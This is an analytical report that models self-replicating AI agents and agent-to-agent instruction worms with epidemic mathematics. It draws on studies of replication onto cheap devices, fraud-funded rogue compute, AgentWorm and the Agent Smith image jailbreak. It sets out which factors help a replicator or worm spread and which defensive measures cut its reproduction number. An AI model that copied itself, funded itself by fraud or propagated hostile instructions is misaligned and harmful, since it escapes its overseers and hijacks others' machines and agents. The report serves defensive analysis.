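Another experiment tested whether a small agent could prepare unfamiliar devices. Qwen3.5-9B, which has 9 billion parameters, got a model to load and produce output on eight of nine hardware types. *Anthropic warns self-replicating AI could spread to your smart devices* (2026), a summary by the security company Red Code, notes that the agent installed a different model, Llama3.1-8B. The test didn't show that the installed model could prepare further devices, so it is useful evidence about set-up but doesn't demonstrate replication.

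Nolan reports that the agents' success at the set-up task rose from 45% in the first generation to as high as 84% later, once models left notes for future copies of themselves. Red Code reports that advice from Opus 4.8, a much more capable model, made no measurable difference, so knowledge of the particular devices may have mattered more than general ability. If a replicator outside the laboratory passed on such notes, its transmission rate could nearly double after the early generations, and an R0 measured at the start would be too low.

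The end-to-end trials used eight cloud machines that emulated Android devices behind a firewall. The researchers planted a worm on one machine and instructed it to find the others, copy itself to them and set up a working model on each. Of the open-weight models they tested, only GLM-5.2, a larger model from the Chinese company Z.ai, completed the whole cycle. It reached all eight machines in four of five trials.

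With four successes in five trials, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 28% to 99%. The trials also had too few hosts to give an estimate of the basic reproduction number, R0. When one unit spreads to seven more machines and then runs out of targets, the eight units have made seven copies, an average of 0.875 each. Any closed test that starts with one unit will give an average below 1, however easily the agent spreads. To estimate R0, evaluators would have to record how many copies each unit makes while most hosts are still free.

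Zhou and Freeman expect a doubling time of days, which is in line with Anthropic's estimates of set-up time. Red Code gives those estimates as 28–51 hours with the 9-billion-parameter model and 71–150 hours with the 26-billion-parameter one. If those are the times for one complete copy, and no units fail, the population would double every one to two days with the smaller model and every three to six days with the larger one. That would be slow for a computer worm, but at three days per doubling, one unit would still become about a thousand in a month.

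The study also forecasts that models of up to 30 billion parameters will match GLM-5.2's performance on these tests by the end of 2026, if they keep improving at their historical rate. Such a model could carry out replication in a simplified setting. It would need at least as much memory as today's models of the same size, so it would still have to run across many 4 GB boxes.

### What the critics dispute

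Gregory Kurtzer, founder of the Linux distribution Rocky Linux and chief executive of the software company CIQ, rejected the study's headline claim. He pointed out that the researchers' own software launched the agents, that the agents had instructions to spread, and that the researchers had left the target machines open to anyone. In a post that Nolan quotes, Kurtzer called the experiment "engineered to succeed" and argued that it still hadn't demonstrated the claim in its title. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) reports similar objections from the AI researcher Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and from Brandon Vigliarolo of The Register. Ethan Mollick, a professor at Wharton, was more sympathetic and took the study as a reminder to watch for capability thresholds.

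The objection about instructions matters much less for an epidemic model than for judging whether an AI system would decide to replicate on its own. A person could release an agent with those instructions, and its transmission rate would be the same as if it had chosen the goal itself.

Zhou and Freeman call their results an upper bound because the devices in their trials had an open port. The success rate across all reachable devices could be much lower. If, for illustration, one reachable device in 50 had such a port open, and the agent had no other way in, an 80% success rate on open devices would mean a q of 1.6% across all of them. An agent that could break into closed devices would do better, but these trials didn't test break-ins.

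The most important objection about hardware is that GLM-5.2, the one open-weight model that completed the cycle, directed the copying from a separate server instead of running on the devices it was spreading to. The Dispute Index explains that the emulated devices were too small to run it, and Zhou and Freeman acknowledge this too. Outside a laboratory, a worm built this way would depend on a server that someone has to pay for or steal, and defenders who found that server could stop every copy from spreading further. The system in Zhou and Freeman's end-to-end trials therefore had a central point to shut off, unlike the small-model replicator they warn about, which would have "no centralized point to shut off."

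In the tests, a 26-billion-parameter model ran on cheap boxes, a 9-billion-parameter agent set up many kinds of device, and a larger model completed a full cycle in an easy environment. No single model did all of this on the cheap hardware. The critics are right that the study doesn't demonstrate a self-sustaining replicator, though it doesn't claim to. Its forecast is harder to dismiss because the remaining gap is partly due to limits in model ability, which has been improving quickly.

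### Units spread over several hosts

Splitting a model across boxes solves the memory problem but makes each unit more fragile. Suppose a unit needs 15 boxes and has no spares, so losing any one box stops it. Suppose also that 1% of boxes drop out each day because owners unplug them, reset them or lose their connection. The loss rates add up, so the unit's loss rate is about 15% per day, which gives it a 14% chance of stopping within a day. The unit lasts less than a week on average, compared with 100 days for a single box.

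Each copy also needs 15 new hosts instead of one. How much this slows spread depends on whether the agent can reuse its work. If it works out the procedure once and then repeats it by script, 50,000 tokens might cover all 15 hosts, and a copy takes 36 hours. The unit has an 80% chance of surviving that long, so R is 4. If the agent needs 50,000 tokens for each host, a copy takes 22 days. The unit then has a 3.5% chance of surviving to finish one, and R is 0.04. With these illustrative losses, R equals 1 when a copy takes 4.6 days, or roughly 10,000 tokens per host.

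Anthropic's estimate of 71–150 hours for the 26-billion-parameter model spans that break-even point of 110 hours. At 71 hours per copy, the population would double about every eight days instead of every three, and at 150 hours it would shrink. So whether such a replicator spreads could depend on how often people unplug their TV boxes, which a test on emulated devices can't measure.

This fragility helps defenders because they don't have to find a whole unit. If copying takes 36 hours, cleaning an extra 2.1% of boxes per day would bring R down to 1. If the same model fit on one box and took as long to copy itself, defenders would need a detection rate of about 0.46 per day, more than 20 times as high.

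Keeping even one or two spare boxes raises R substantially. Suppose the unit keeps one spare that takes over as soon as another box fails, and then needs 36 hours to prepare a new spare. The unit fails only if it loses a second box during those 36 hours, so its average life rises from less than a week to more than five weeks. Even in the slow case, where every box takes 36 hours to set up, R rises from 0.04 to about 0.7. A second spare would raise it well above 1. These figures account for boxes lost while a copy is being built, but they assume that the remaining boxes can bring in a spare without interrupting the model. Zhou and Freeman's demonstration shows that 15 boxes can run a model together, but not that they can keep it running as boxes come and go.

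A replicator also faces a trade-off in choosing its model, because a smaller model needs fewer machines, breaks down less often and writes faster than a larger one, but makes more mistakes. Improvements in small models reduce this trade-off, so the forecast matters more than the speed of 0.39 tokens a second. If a model that fitted on one machine could replicate reliably, the 15-fold increases in loss rate and demand for hosts would both disappear.

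### Rented hardware

A replicator can avoid weak devices by paying for good ones. It then needs an income, and its growth depends on how much money each unit has left after paying for its own computing. If units spend everything they have left on new copies, and none of them fail, the population's growth rate is

(income − running cost) / cost of starting a copy.

Suppose a unit earns $60 a day, costs $48 a day to run and needs $120 to start a copy. It has $12 left each day to spend on copies, so the population grows by 10% a day and doubles about once a week. Because this surplus is small relative to the running cost, a 10% rise in that cost, to $52.80, cuts the surplus by 40%, to $7.20. Growth also falls by 40%, to 6% a day, and the doubling time rises to almost 12 days.

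| Illustrative case | Left over per day | Daily growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting figures | $12.00 | 10% | 7 days |
| Running cost 10% higher | $7.20 | 6% | 12 days |
| Income 10% lower | $6.00 | 5% | 14 days |
| Cost of starting a copy 10% higher | $12.00 | 9.1% | 8 days |

Raising the daily price of computing or reducing daily income therefore limits spread much more than a one-time charge of the same percentage. The difference shrinks as the profit margin grows. A 10% rise in rent would barely affect a unit that earned $200 a day with the same costs.

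Vendors can also close accounts, which adds to the removal rate. The money left over sets the transmission rate, which is 0.10 new units per day in the starting case. If vendors close 5% of accounts per day and nothing else fails, R is 0.10/0.05, or 2. R falls to 1.2 with the higher running cost and to exactly 1 with the lower income. A unit has to last long enough to pay for its replacement, which takes ten days in the starting case and almost 17 after the rise in running cost.

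In 2025, Black and colleagues tested seven frontier AI models on the steps of self-replication. The best models consistently did well at obtaining computing power, including navigating providers' interfaces, but struggled to replicate onto the hardware and keep access to it. In terms of the epidemic model, renting the first server looked easier than starting a copy there or keeping the removal rate low. No AI model could yet do every step, and the researchers cautioned that one that could might still fail to complete the whole process.

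*The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (November 2024), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, describes a scenario in which AI agents outside anyone's control earn or steal money, buy or steal GPUs and use them to run more agents. METR found no decisive barrier to these agents growing to the equivalent of thousands or millions of human workers. For example, it estimated that they would take in hundreds of millions of dollars a year if they captured 5% of the market for business email compromise, a fraud in which someone poses as a colleague or supplier to obtain a payment. METR also thought that authorities would struggle to shut down agents spread across hidden clusters of machines.

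At the illustrative running cost of $48 a day, a unit costs about $17,500 a year, so that income of $200 million a year would sustain around 11,400 units. A million units would need $17.5 billion a year. At this running cost, the one source of income could plausibly support METR's lower figure, but the upper figure would need much cheaper computing or many more sources of income.

The formula also assumes that every new unit earns as much as the last, which can't continue in a limited market. Once agents have taken all the fraud income available to them, adding units only divides the same money further, so income per unit falls until it equals the running cost and growth stops. This limits growth in the same way as a finite pool of hosts, but the limit is in dollars instead of machines. Higher rental prices would lower the limit, and large-scale demand from the replicators themselves could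 raise those prices.

Since METR wrote, agents have completed full replication cycles in laboratories, including on a single data-center GPU, and Zhou and Freeman have shown that a useful model can at least run on a set of boxes that cost $825 in total. A replicator that stole household devices could grow without paying rent, so its income would matter less than in METR's scenario. The financial estimates have not had a comparable test. Zhou and Freeman supplied the devices and the controlling server, so their results don't show whether an agent would earn enough to replace that hardware.

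## How do differences between hosts and the shape of the network change the threshold?

The formulas so far use averages across all hosts. In a real organization, only a minority of machines can run a replicator's model, and some accounts give access to hundreds of other machines while others give access to none. These differences can move R from one side of 1 to the other even when the averages stay the same.

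### Two kinds of host

Like Guan and colleagues' worm, a replicator may use both capable machines, which run the model, and light devices, which send their queries to them. Suppose, for illustration, that units on the two kinds of host produce these numbers of new units over their whole lives:

| | From one capable machine | From one light device |
|---|---|---|
| New units on capable machines | 0.6 | 0.4 |
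| New units on light devices | 1.5 | 0 |

Epidemiologists call this table a next-generation matrix. Diekmann, Heesterbeek and Roberts (2010), in *The construction of next-generation matrices for compartmental epidemic models*, define R0 as its largest eigenvalue, which is the factor by which the population grows per generation once the mix of types has settled. For two types,

R = ½[t + √(t² − 4D)],

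where t is the sum of the diagonal entries (0.6 + 0) and D is their product minus the product of the other two (0 − 0.6). This gives R ≈ 1.13.

Neither type could sustain the spread alone, because each capable machine leads directly to only 0.6 new capable machines on average, and light devices produce no other light devices. The population grows because each capable machine also leads to 1.5 light devices, which together lead to another 0.6 capable machines, for a total of 1.2.

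If an outbreak starts with 100 capable machines, the next four generations contain 60, 96, 94 and 114 capable machines and 150, 90, 144 and 140 light devices. A defender who counted only capable machines would see a 40% drop at first and might conclude that the outbreak was ending.

Sampling hosts at random can mislead in the same way. Suppose a capable machine produces 2.1 new units in total, a light device produces 0.4, and light devices outnumber capable machines nine to one on the network. An evaluator who averaged over randomly chosen hosts would get 0.57. But the share of the replicator's own population on capable machines settles at about 43%, and averaging over that mix gives the correct figure of 1.13.

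Cutting either cross-link stops the growth. R falls to 0.6 if light devices can't reach capable machines or if capable machines can't set up light devices. Partly blocking a link can also be enough. *Reproduction numbers of infectious disease models* (van den Driessche, 2017) explains how to calculate a target reproduction number for any set of entries in the matrix. Blocking a share of 1 − 1/(that number) of the traffic those entries represent brings R down to 1. Here the target number is 1.5 for each cross-link, so defenders would need to block a third of the traffic on either one.

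The same method shows how many hosts of one type defenders would have to protect. Each capable machine leads to copies on 0.6 + 0.4 × 1.5 = 1.2 other capable machines, counting both direct copies and those made through light devices, so protecting one capable machine in six is enough. If defenders protected only light devices, they would have to protect one in three. *Individual and neighborhood based socioeconomic factors relevant for contact behaviour* compares such strategies by the share of the whole population they cover. With nine light devices to each capable machine, defenders would have to protect 1.7% of all hosts if they chose capable machines and 30% if they chose light devices.

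*Structure of epidemic models* points out that no intervention restricted to one group can control an infection that can sustain itself in the other. This approach would therefore fail if each infected light device infected an average of 1.1 other light devices, even if every capable machine were protected.

Bovine tuberculosis in Britain may be a case of two hosts sustaining an infection together. *Eliminating bovine tuberculosis in cattle and badgers* collects published reproduction numbers just above 1 for badgers and from 1.01 to 4.9 for cattle. These estimates didn't separate out infections that passed through the other species, so they may include them. If they do, neither species might be able to sustain the disease alone. But some badger estimates rose with the length of observation, which would fit cattle sustaining the disease by themselves. An evaluator who measured a replicator's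 spread on one type of machine could similarly be unable to tell whether that spread depended on other types.

*Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* builds a next-generation matrix for agents that run on different model families. Each entry is the result of applying the paper's R0 formula to one pair of families. A company could therefore test two families separately, find R below 1 for each, and still have R above 1 when it runs both together. The paper gives no values for the matrix, because measuring contact and recovery rates would require experiments on whole groups of agents.

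The matrix also treats units as independent, but light devices stop when they lose their capable machine. Protecting capable machines therefore probably helps more than calculated.

### Even and uneven networks

Hosts of the same type can still differ in how many others they can reach. A network model represents each host as a point and links two hosts if a unit on one could spread to the other. A host's degree is its number of links. T is the probability that a unit spreads along a given link before it is lost.

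Newman (2002), in *The spread of epidemic disease on networks*, solved the SIR model on such a network by treating it as percolation, the problem of how far a fluid can seep through a porous material. Mark each link with probability T, meaning that the infection would cross it. An outbreak then reaches exactly those hosts that marked links connect to the first one. At low T the marked links form small clusters, but above a critical value one cluster contains a sizeable share of the network. On a network that is otherwise random,

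R = T × (mean squared degree − mean degree) / mean degree.

The squared degree appears because well-connected hosts are both more likely to be infected and able to infect more hosts. A host with 20 links is 20 times as likely to be at the end of a randomly chosen link as a host with one, and once infected, it can spread the agent along its 19 other links.

These two illustrative networks have the same average degree:

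| Network | Mean squared degree | R when T is 10% | T needed for R = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every host has 4 links | 16 | 0.3 | 33% |
| 90% of hosts have 2 links and 10% have 22 | 52 | 1.2 | 8.3% |

A short test could easily miss this difference. In both networks, a randomly chosen first host has four links and infects 0.4 others on average. The spread differs only from the second generation on, when the infection has begun to reach the well-connected hosts, or hubs.

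Newman's example was a network in which most hosts had few links and a small number had many. Newman predicted a critical value of 0.329 for T, and simulations with 100,000 hosts gave about 0.32. A model with even mixing and the same average number of infections per case gave a critical value of 0.558, so a T of 0.45 would have seemed safe under that model even though it was above the network's threshold.

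A hub matters less if units are too slow to use all its links. Newman considers the case in which T is inversely proportional to the infected host's degree, so that a unit on a hub makes no more copies than a unit elsewhere. If units in the uneven network make 0.4 copies on average regardless of their host, R falls from 1.2 to 0.3, the same as in the even network. Newman concludes that this kind of infection can't spread, but that is because the formula in this case allows each host at most one new infection on average. A replicator with time for several copies could still spread. A unit that needs 36 hours per copy, like the one on TV boxes, would gain little from landing on a machine with 500 stored passwords. Hubs would help much more with an instruction that an agent can forward to 500 contacts at once.

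The formula also assumes that the network has few short loops. *Epidemic processes in complex networks* (2014) notes that the threshold is exact for tree-like networks. Real contacts tend to cluster, because people who work with the same colleague often work with each other. In an extreme case, the even network could be made up of separate groups of five hosts, each linked to the other four in its group. The formula would still give an R of 3 at T = 100%, but no outbreak could infect more than five hosts.

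### When cleaned hosts can catch it again

In the SIS model a hub can be infected repeatedly, which makes it more dangerous. Let β now be the rate of spread along each link. The adjacency matrix is a table with a 1 for every linked pair of hosts and a 0 for every other pair. If λ₁ is its largest eigenvalue, the standard approximation puts the threshold at

β/γ = 1/λ₁.

In the even network λ₁ is 4, so the threshold is 0.25. In the uneven one λ₁ is about 13, and the threshold falls to about 0.08.

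*Exact Markovian SIR and SIS epidemics on networks and an upper bound* (Van Mieghem, 2014) shows that 1/λ₁ is a lower bound on the true threshold. Keeping β/γ below this bound protects the network from lasting, large-scale infection, but an infection may also die out when β/γ is slightly above it. The bound also applies to the SIR model and to networks with one-way links.

A star network, in which one hub connects to many hosts that have no other links, shows why reinfection matters. *Thresholds for epidemic spreading in networks* (Castellano and Pastor-Satorras, 2010) puts the star's threshold at 1 divided by the square root of the hub's degree, which is 0.05 for a hub with 400 links. At this ratio of infection rate to cleanup rate, the hub infects about 20 neighbors before someone cleans it. Each neighbor then has roughly a 5% chance of reinfecting the hub, so together they reinfect it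 about once on average. Above the threshold, the hub and its neighbors can keep reinfecting each other and spread the infection to the rest of the network. An assistant that handles a shared inbox could act as such a hub if operators kept resetting it without fixing the weakness.

In the SIR model each host can be infected only once, so this loop can't form. *Got the Flu (or Mumps)?* (2010) claimed that in any standard epidemic model, a network's shape affects the threshold only through λ₁. Castellano and Pastor-Satorras tested this with SIR simulations. The eigenvalue rule predicted thresholds between 0.06 and 0.11, depending on the size of the network, but the simulations agreed much better with the threshold of 0.31 predicted from the hosts' degrees. *Thresholds for virus spread on networks* gives a simpler counterexample, a ring in which each host has two neighbors. Here λ₁ is 2, yet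 the expected size of an SIR outbreak doesn't grow with the ring. Even if each transmission succeeds 90% of the time, the infection travels an average of only nine hosts in each direction before it stops. Defenders can therefore use the eigenvalue rule as a cautious target, but it is a poor way to predict whether an infection that leaves hosts immune will spread.

*Epidemic spreading in scale-free networks* (Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani, 2001) shows that hubs can eliminate the threshold. In a scale-free network, the share of hosts with a given degree falls as a power of that degree, so a few hosts have very many links. When the exponent is between 2 and 3, the mean squared degree grows without limit as the network grows, and the threshold falls to zero. The paper's SIS simulations, on networks of up to 8.5 million hosts, showed no threshold.

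Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani also found that weak infections stay rare. In their network, where hosts had six links on average, their approximate formula gives an infected share of about 7% when β/γ is 0.1 and 0.25% when it is 0.05. They thought this could explain why 814 computer viruses recorded between 1996 and 2000 typically lasted 6 to 14 months at low levels, although antivirus software was usually available within days or weeks. Kephart and White had attributed slow growth to people exchanging software within local circles. Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani assumed that viruses spread over a network shaped like the internet and didn't map actual exchanges, so their fit to the data doesn't rule out the older explanation.

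*Nature of the epidemic threshold for the susceptible-infected-susceptible dynamics in networks* (Boguñá, Castellano and Pastor-Satorras, 2013) found that the SIS threshold also vanishes in many random networks with less extreme hubs. *Epidemic spreading in complex networks with degree correlations* found that it vanishes in scale-free networks regardless of how hubs connect to one another. But these results apply to networks that grow without limit, and Van Mieghem points out that any finite network has a threshold above zero. For example, if a company's largest hub has 10,000 links, the star formula gives a threshold of about 1%.

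The threshold also depends on how long links last. Castellano and Pastor-Satorras caution that real contacts often change quickly, so a hub's neighbors may no longer be connected to it by the time they could reinfect it. With fast-changing links, the threshold vanishes only in networks with the most extreme hubs. A fixed network is probably a better model for links created by stored passwords, which can last for months, than for messages between agents that work together for ten minutes.

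### Superspreading

The probability that a single seed starts an outbreak depends on more than R. In *Second look at the spread of epidemics on networks*, Kenah and Robins show that Newman's percolation model gives the right threshold and final size, but the wrong probability of an epidemic when some hosts stay infectious longer than others. A host that stays infectious for a long time is likely to spread the infection along many of its links, and one that is infectious only briefly is likely to spread it along none, so transmissions from the same host aren't independent.

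Lloyd-Smith and colleagues, in *Superspreading and the effect of individual variation on disease emergence* (2005), studied such variation after some people with SARS had infected unusually many others. They let each case have its own expected number of new infections, drawn from a skewed distribution with mean R. The dispersion k measures how uneven that distribution is. A small k means that most cases infect nobody and a few infect many. The probability z that a line from one seed dies out then satisfies

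z = [1 + R(1 − z)/k]^(−k).

For R = 1.5 this gives:

| Dispersion k | Units that make no copies | One seed dies out | Ten independent seeds all die out |
|---|---|---|---|
| No underlying differences between units (k very large) | 22% | 42% | 0.02% |
| 1 | 40% | 67% | 1.7% |
| 0.2 | 65% | 88% | 28% |

The middle row matches the earlier constant-rate result, 1/R. With k = 0.2 most releases fail, but the average is still 1.5, so the few surviving lines must be larger. After the early generations, they are on average nearly three times as large as surviving lines with k = 1. When spread is this uneven, a record of failed outbreaks is even weaker evidence of safety. Spread is probably uneven for some AI agents, since 53% of infected assistants in *Share-Borne AI Virus* infected no others.

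Superspreading can come from having many contacts or from being unusually infectious. *The counterintuitive implications of superspreading diseases* explains that people with many contacts also tend to catch a disease early, so an outbreak can slow down once they have been infected. People who are more infectious for biological reasons aren't necessarily more likely to catch it, and they can keep driving the outbreak throughout. A replicator unit on an administrator's laptop resembles the person with many contacts, while one on a fast GPU is more like the highly infectious person, unless the replicator looks for GPUs.

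When links run one way, the hosts that can spread an infection most widely may not be the ones most likely to catch it. *The structure and function of complex networks* observes that computer viruses, unlike most human diseases, normally spread over directed networks. Suppose links in the uneven network run one way and T is still 10%. If the hosts with 22 outgoing links also have 22 incoming ones, R is 1.3. If incoming links are unrelated to outgoing ones, R is only 0.4. A newsletter agent that writes to thousands of people but reads messages from one editor is therefore hard to infect, which makes it a much less dangerous hub than a help-desk agent that reads everyone's requests and replies to everyone.

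### Which network counts

The links that matter depend on how the replicator spreads, so a map of the physical wiring may be of little use. For weight-carrying spread, a link requires a route to the target machine and a way in, such as a stored password, an access key or a vulnerability. Two machines in different countries can be neighbors if one holds a working key to the other. The new host must also be able to get the model's weights, either over the same route or by downloading them from elsewhere.

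For instruction-borne spread, the links are messages and anything else that one agent writes and another reads. The assistants in *Share-Borne AI Virus* had no direct communication channel or shared memory. They were connected only through files their users exchanged, so a map of agent-to-agent messages would have shown no links.

Software supply forms another network, with one-way links from each publisher to its users. The compromised cline package reached about 4,000 machines through such links. A compromised publisher can seed thousands of hosts at once, but supply links contribute to further spread only if units on those hosts can reach a publisher in turn. Otherwise, further spread depends on passwords, messages or other links.

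Links can also exist where nobody intended them. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* examined 14 deployments of AI agents, taken from public code, in which separate test runs might communicate. In one, the default settings put separate containers (isolated software environments) on the same network, and the researchers passed three test messages from one container to another. In another, each project had its own network, and the same kind of connection failed. The paper distinguishes these potential paths from the contacts agents use. Counting every potential path would overestimate R, but counting only contacts seen in normal work could underestimate it, because a replicator may look for paths that ordinary agents ignore.

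It may even create new connections. In the Hugging Face incident, the message board gave each of its roughly 1,200 participants a possible route to all the others. Adding connections in this way can greatly raise λ₁ without changing any individual agent.

### Segmentation and protecting hubs

Segmentation divides a network into parts and restricts traffic between them. Suppose an organization has two similar departments, and each unit makes an average of 0.8 new units in its own department and 0.3 in the other, so R is 1.1. If segmentation reduces the 0.3 to below 0.2, R falls below 1 and the spread dies out in both departments.

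This lowers R only if the blocked attempts disappear. If agents redirect them to hosts in their own department, each unit still makes 1.1 new units there and R doesn't change. In the SIS model, the threshold depends on the network's largest eigenvalue, which for a network cut into separate pieces is the largest eigenvalue of any single piece. One densely connected department can therefore keep the threshold where it was, however well the others are separated.

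When R is above 1 inside a segment, segmentation can still limit the damage. If an outbreak in one segment produces 500 units, and each has a 1% chance of starting a unit in another segment, the outbreak seeds five units elsewhere on average. With R = 1.1 in the other segments and constant rates, the lines descending from five independent seeds would all die out about 62% of the time. The barrier gives the other segments a good chance of avoiding an outbreak and gives defenders more time, though it doesn't stop the outbreak where it began.

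Defenders can often protect fewer hosts if they start with the hubs. In the uneven network with T at 10%, R is 1.2. To bring R down to 1, defenders must make about 17% of hosts immune if they choose them at random. If they choose only hubs, the hosts with 22 links, they need to make about 17% of the hubs immune, which is 1.7% of all hosts. Protecting every hub would lower R to 0.045. Newman notes that percolation methods can handle both targeted and random vaccination.

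A hub's protection has to last, because in the SIS model a hub that operators only reset can catch the infection again from its neighbors. Operators could protect a machine by removing stored keys that it doesn't need. They could protect an agent by preventing it from acting on instructions in the messages it reads, or from forwarding them without approval.

The tenfold reduction also depends on finding the right hubs. A security team might rank hosts by network traffic when the replicator spreads through stored passwords. If a host's traffic is unrelated to how many other hosts its stored passwords unlock, the team's choices are no better than random, and it would again have to protect about 17% of all hosts.

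## How do harmful instructions spread among agents that are already running?

Harmful instructions spread between running agents as text alone, so they avoid the downloads, memory limits and copying times that slow down an agent copying its own model weights. The speed of spread depends on how often agents read new text, in messages, shared files or add-ons, and how often they write text themselves.

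Suppose an infected agent contacts c other agents per cycle (a cycle might be a chat round or a scheduled wake-up), and each contact with a clean agent produces another spreader with probability s. Early on, β = cs, and

R = cs/γ,

where γ is the rate per cycle at which infected agents lose the instructions.

An agent's permission settings can change either part of this fraction. Zha and Wang (2026), in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, tested this on an agent framework that they don't name because its developers are still working on a fix. Switching off messaging left the hostile instructions in an infected agent's files but kept the agent from passing them on, so β fell to zero. Switching off file writing instead kept the agent from saving the instructions, which raises γ, but it could still pass them on. Only switching off both stopped the worm completely, and that also stopped the agent's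 legitimate work.

The same worm spread across different frameworks in a chain of three agents, with no human help after the first message. Its speed depended mainly on the "heartbeat," the interval at which an agent wakes to check for tasks. Both models in Zha and Wang's compliance test, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, complied every time. They are old by late-2026 standards, so the result is a poor guide to current agents.

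### Agent Smith

*Agent Smith* (Gu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) was an early paper to apply an epidemic equation to this kind of spread. The researchers simulated up to a million agents running LLaVA-1.5, a model that handles images and text. Each agent kept an album of pictures it had seen recently. The researchers altered one picture so that agents tended to pick it from their albums and behave harmfully after seeing it, then placed it in a single agent's album.

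In each round, the simulation paired the agents at random. One agent in each pair chose a picture and sent it with a question to the other, which stored the picture. After 27 to 31 rounds, nearly all of the million agents were infected.

Let x be the share of agents carrying the picture, β the probability that a carrier infects a clean partner when it asks the question, and γ the probability that a carrier loses the picture in a given round. An agent asks in only half of the rounds, so

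dx/dt = βx(1 − x)/2 − γx.

This is the SIS model with a transmission rate of β/2. R0 is β/(2γ), so the picture dies out if β is no more than 2γ. Otherwise the share of carriers settles at 1 − 2γ/β. With illustrative values of β = 0.9 and γ = 0.1, R0 is 4.5 and 78% of agents end up carrying the picture. To eliminate it, defenders would have to cut its average stay in an album from ten rounds to about two.

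Agents in these simulations recovered when their albums filled up and dropped the oldest pictures, without any cleaning by a defender. A longer memory therefore meant a lower γ. Gu and colleagues left open how to design a practical defense that meets their condition.

They also modeled carrying the picture separately from acting on it. A carrier misbehaves in a given round with probability α, which does not affect the equation for spread. Halving α would halve the visible harm but leave R0 unchanged, so an operator who watched only for harmful answers could think the infection was shrinking when carriers were just misbehaving less often.

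### What happens to text along a chain

The picture in those simulations passed from album to album as a file. Text that an agent has to write out again can change at every hop. *AgentWorm* compares three ways of passing on the same kind of instructions, using 30 chains for each and stopping at five hops:

| How the instructions travel | Average chain length | Chance of success at each hop |
|---|---|---|
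| Add-on from a marketplace | 4.8 hops | 96% |
| Link to a web page | 4.1 hops | 86% |
| Message the agent writes itself | 3.0 hops | 74% |

When agents wrote the messages themselves, an order from a "coordinator" became a suggestion from a peer, and the steps for changing a configuration file grew vaguer. A link or an add-on avoids this because every victim gets the text from the same source, but whoever runs the website or marketplace can remove that source.

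Agents may also leave the instructions out altogether. In a test from *Share-Borne AI Virus*, assistants running DeepSeek-V4-Flash had to copy hostile text from memory into the files they wrote. Infected assistants omitted the text from 32% of their files at the first hop and about 65% at the second and third, though the later figures come from few files. When they included the text, the instruction to spread appeared word for word in 72–80% of the copies.

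A message can change a great deal and still spread well. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) passed ideologies and instructions along chains of agents that met in pairs and kept only their files after each session, losing their conversation history. Some ideologies lost their original content over ten hops while the infection rate held steady. One began as a belief in American dominance and ended as a concern for the Linux computers the agents ran on. In epidemic terms, those agents hadn't recovered, because they were still passing something on, but a defender searching for the original message would have missed them.

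The versions of the instructions that lasted best told each agent to copy the text exactly. The researchers found these versions with an automated search that rewarded spreading, so selection for spreading might also favor exact copying outside a laboratory, although they have no direct evidence of that.

The spread also depended on where an agent stored the text. In the tests of instructions to perform a particular action, 88% of infected agents stored the instructions in the file that defines their identity and goals, which the software loads at the start of every session. These agents infected their next partner 55% of the time. The other 12% used ordinary files and infected their next partner only 17% of the time, mostly because they never brought the subject up. The average across both groups is about 50%, so by Papadopoulos and colleagues' rule of thumb, an infected agent has to meet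 more than two others for the infection to grow.

### AgentWorm's trials and its projection

The *AgentWorm* trials used unmodified OpenClaw software. In each trial, an infected agent had up to three attempts to infect a clean agent, with up to eight turns per attempt. *AgentWorm* tested every combination of three infection routes, three harmful payloads and five models 50 times, for a total of 2,250 trials. A trial counted as a success only if the victim saved the instructions in its configuration file, ran the payload after a restart, and passed the instructions on in a new conversation.

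The worm succeeded in 63% of trials, with rates from 40% for Kimi-K2.5 to 84% for Minimax-M2.5. Add-ons were the most effective route, at 82%. Retries raised the success rate against Kimi-K2.5 from 22% after one attempt to 40% after up to three, so a limit on repeated requests from the same agent could nearly halve s.

In all 90 further trials, the instructions survived five restarts. No agent removed them on its own, so in this setting the recovery rate γ depends entirely on people and the tools they use.

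The researchers then projected the spread through 40,000 agents with the SIS model. Their curve for the average success rate needs these inputs:

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Success per contact | 63% | Measured in the trials |
| Number of agents | 40,000 | OpenClaw's count of active instances |
| Contacts per cycle | 5 | Assumed |
| Infected agents cleaned per cycle | 5% or 50% | Assumed |
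| Mixing | Even | Assumed |
| Length of a cycle | Not specified | — |

One infected agent becomes 1 + 5 × 0.63 = 4.15 after a cycle without cleaning, which corresponds to a continuous rate β of ln 4.15, or 1.42. Cleaning 5% per cycle gives γ = −ln 0.95, or 0.051. The number of infected agents then follows

I(t) = I*/[1 + (I*/I(0) − 1)e^(−(β − γ)t)],

where I* = 40,000 × (1 − γ/β) is the long-run level. Starting from one infected agent, the formula gives about 930 after five cycles and 37,000 after ten, and the curve levels off near 38,600. If operators clean 50% per cycle, γ is 0.69. There are then about 38 infected agents after five cycles and 1,400 after ten, and the curve levels off near 20,500.

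The assumed number of contacts matters much more in the second case. If operators clean a share g of infected agents per cycle, the worm can grow only if

(1 + cs)(1 − g) > 1.

With 5% cleaning, the worm persists if there are more than 0.084 contacts per cycle, or about one every twelve cycles, and almost any plausible contact rate is higher than that. With 50% cleaning, the threshold rises to about 1.6 contacts per cycle, so the projection's own curve for one contact per cycle falls to zero.

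The even-mixing assumption also means that each agent meets five random agents every cycle. Many agents probably talk to the same few agents each time. An infected agent with five fixed peers would infect about 86% of them within two cycles, and after that it could do little except reinfect those that operators had cleaned. Without a steady supply of new contacts, it could not reach the lifetime reproduction numbers of 21 to 32 mentioned earlier.

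The missing cycle length is a more serious problem because agents and people work at different speeds. The paper describes cleaning 5% of infected agents per cycle as occasional manual oversight. That is reasonable if a cycle lasts a day, since operators would then take about 20 days on average to clean an agent. But if agents interact every half hour, 5% per cycle means cleaning more than 90% of infected agents within a day. If operators instead kept to their daily pace while the agents ran 48 cycles a day, R would be 48 times as high as with daily cycles.

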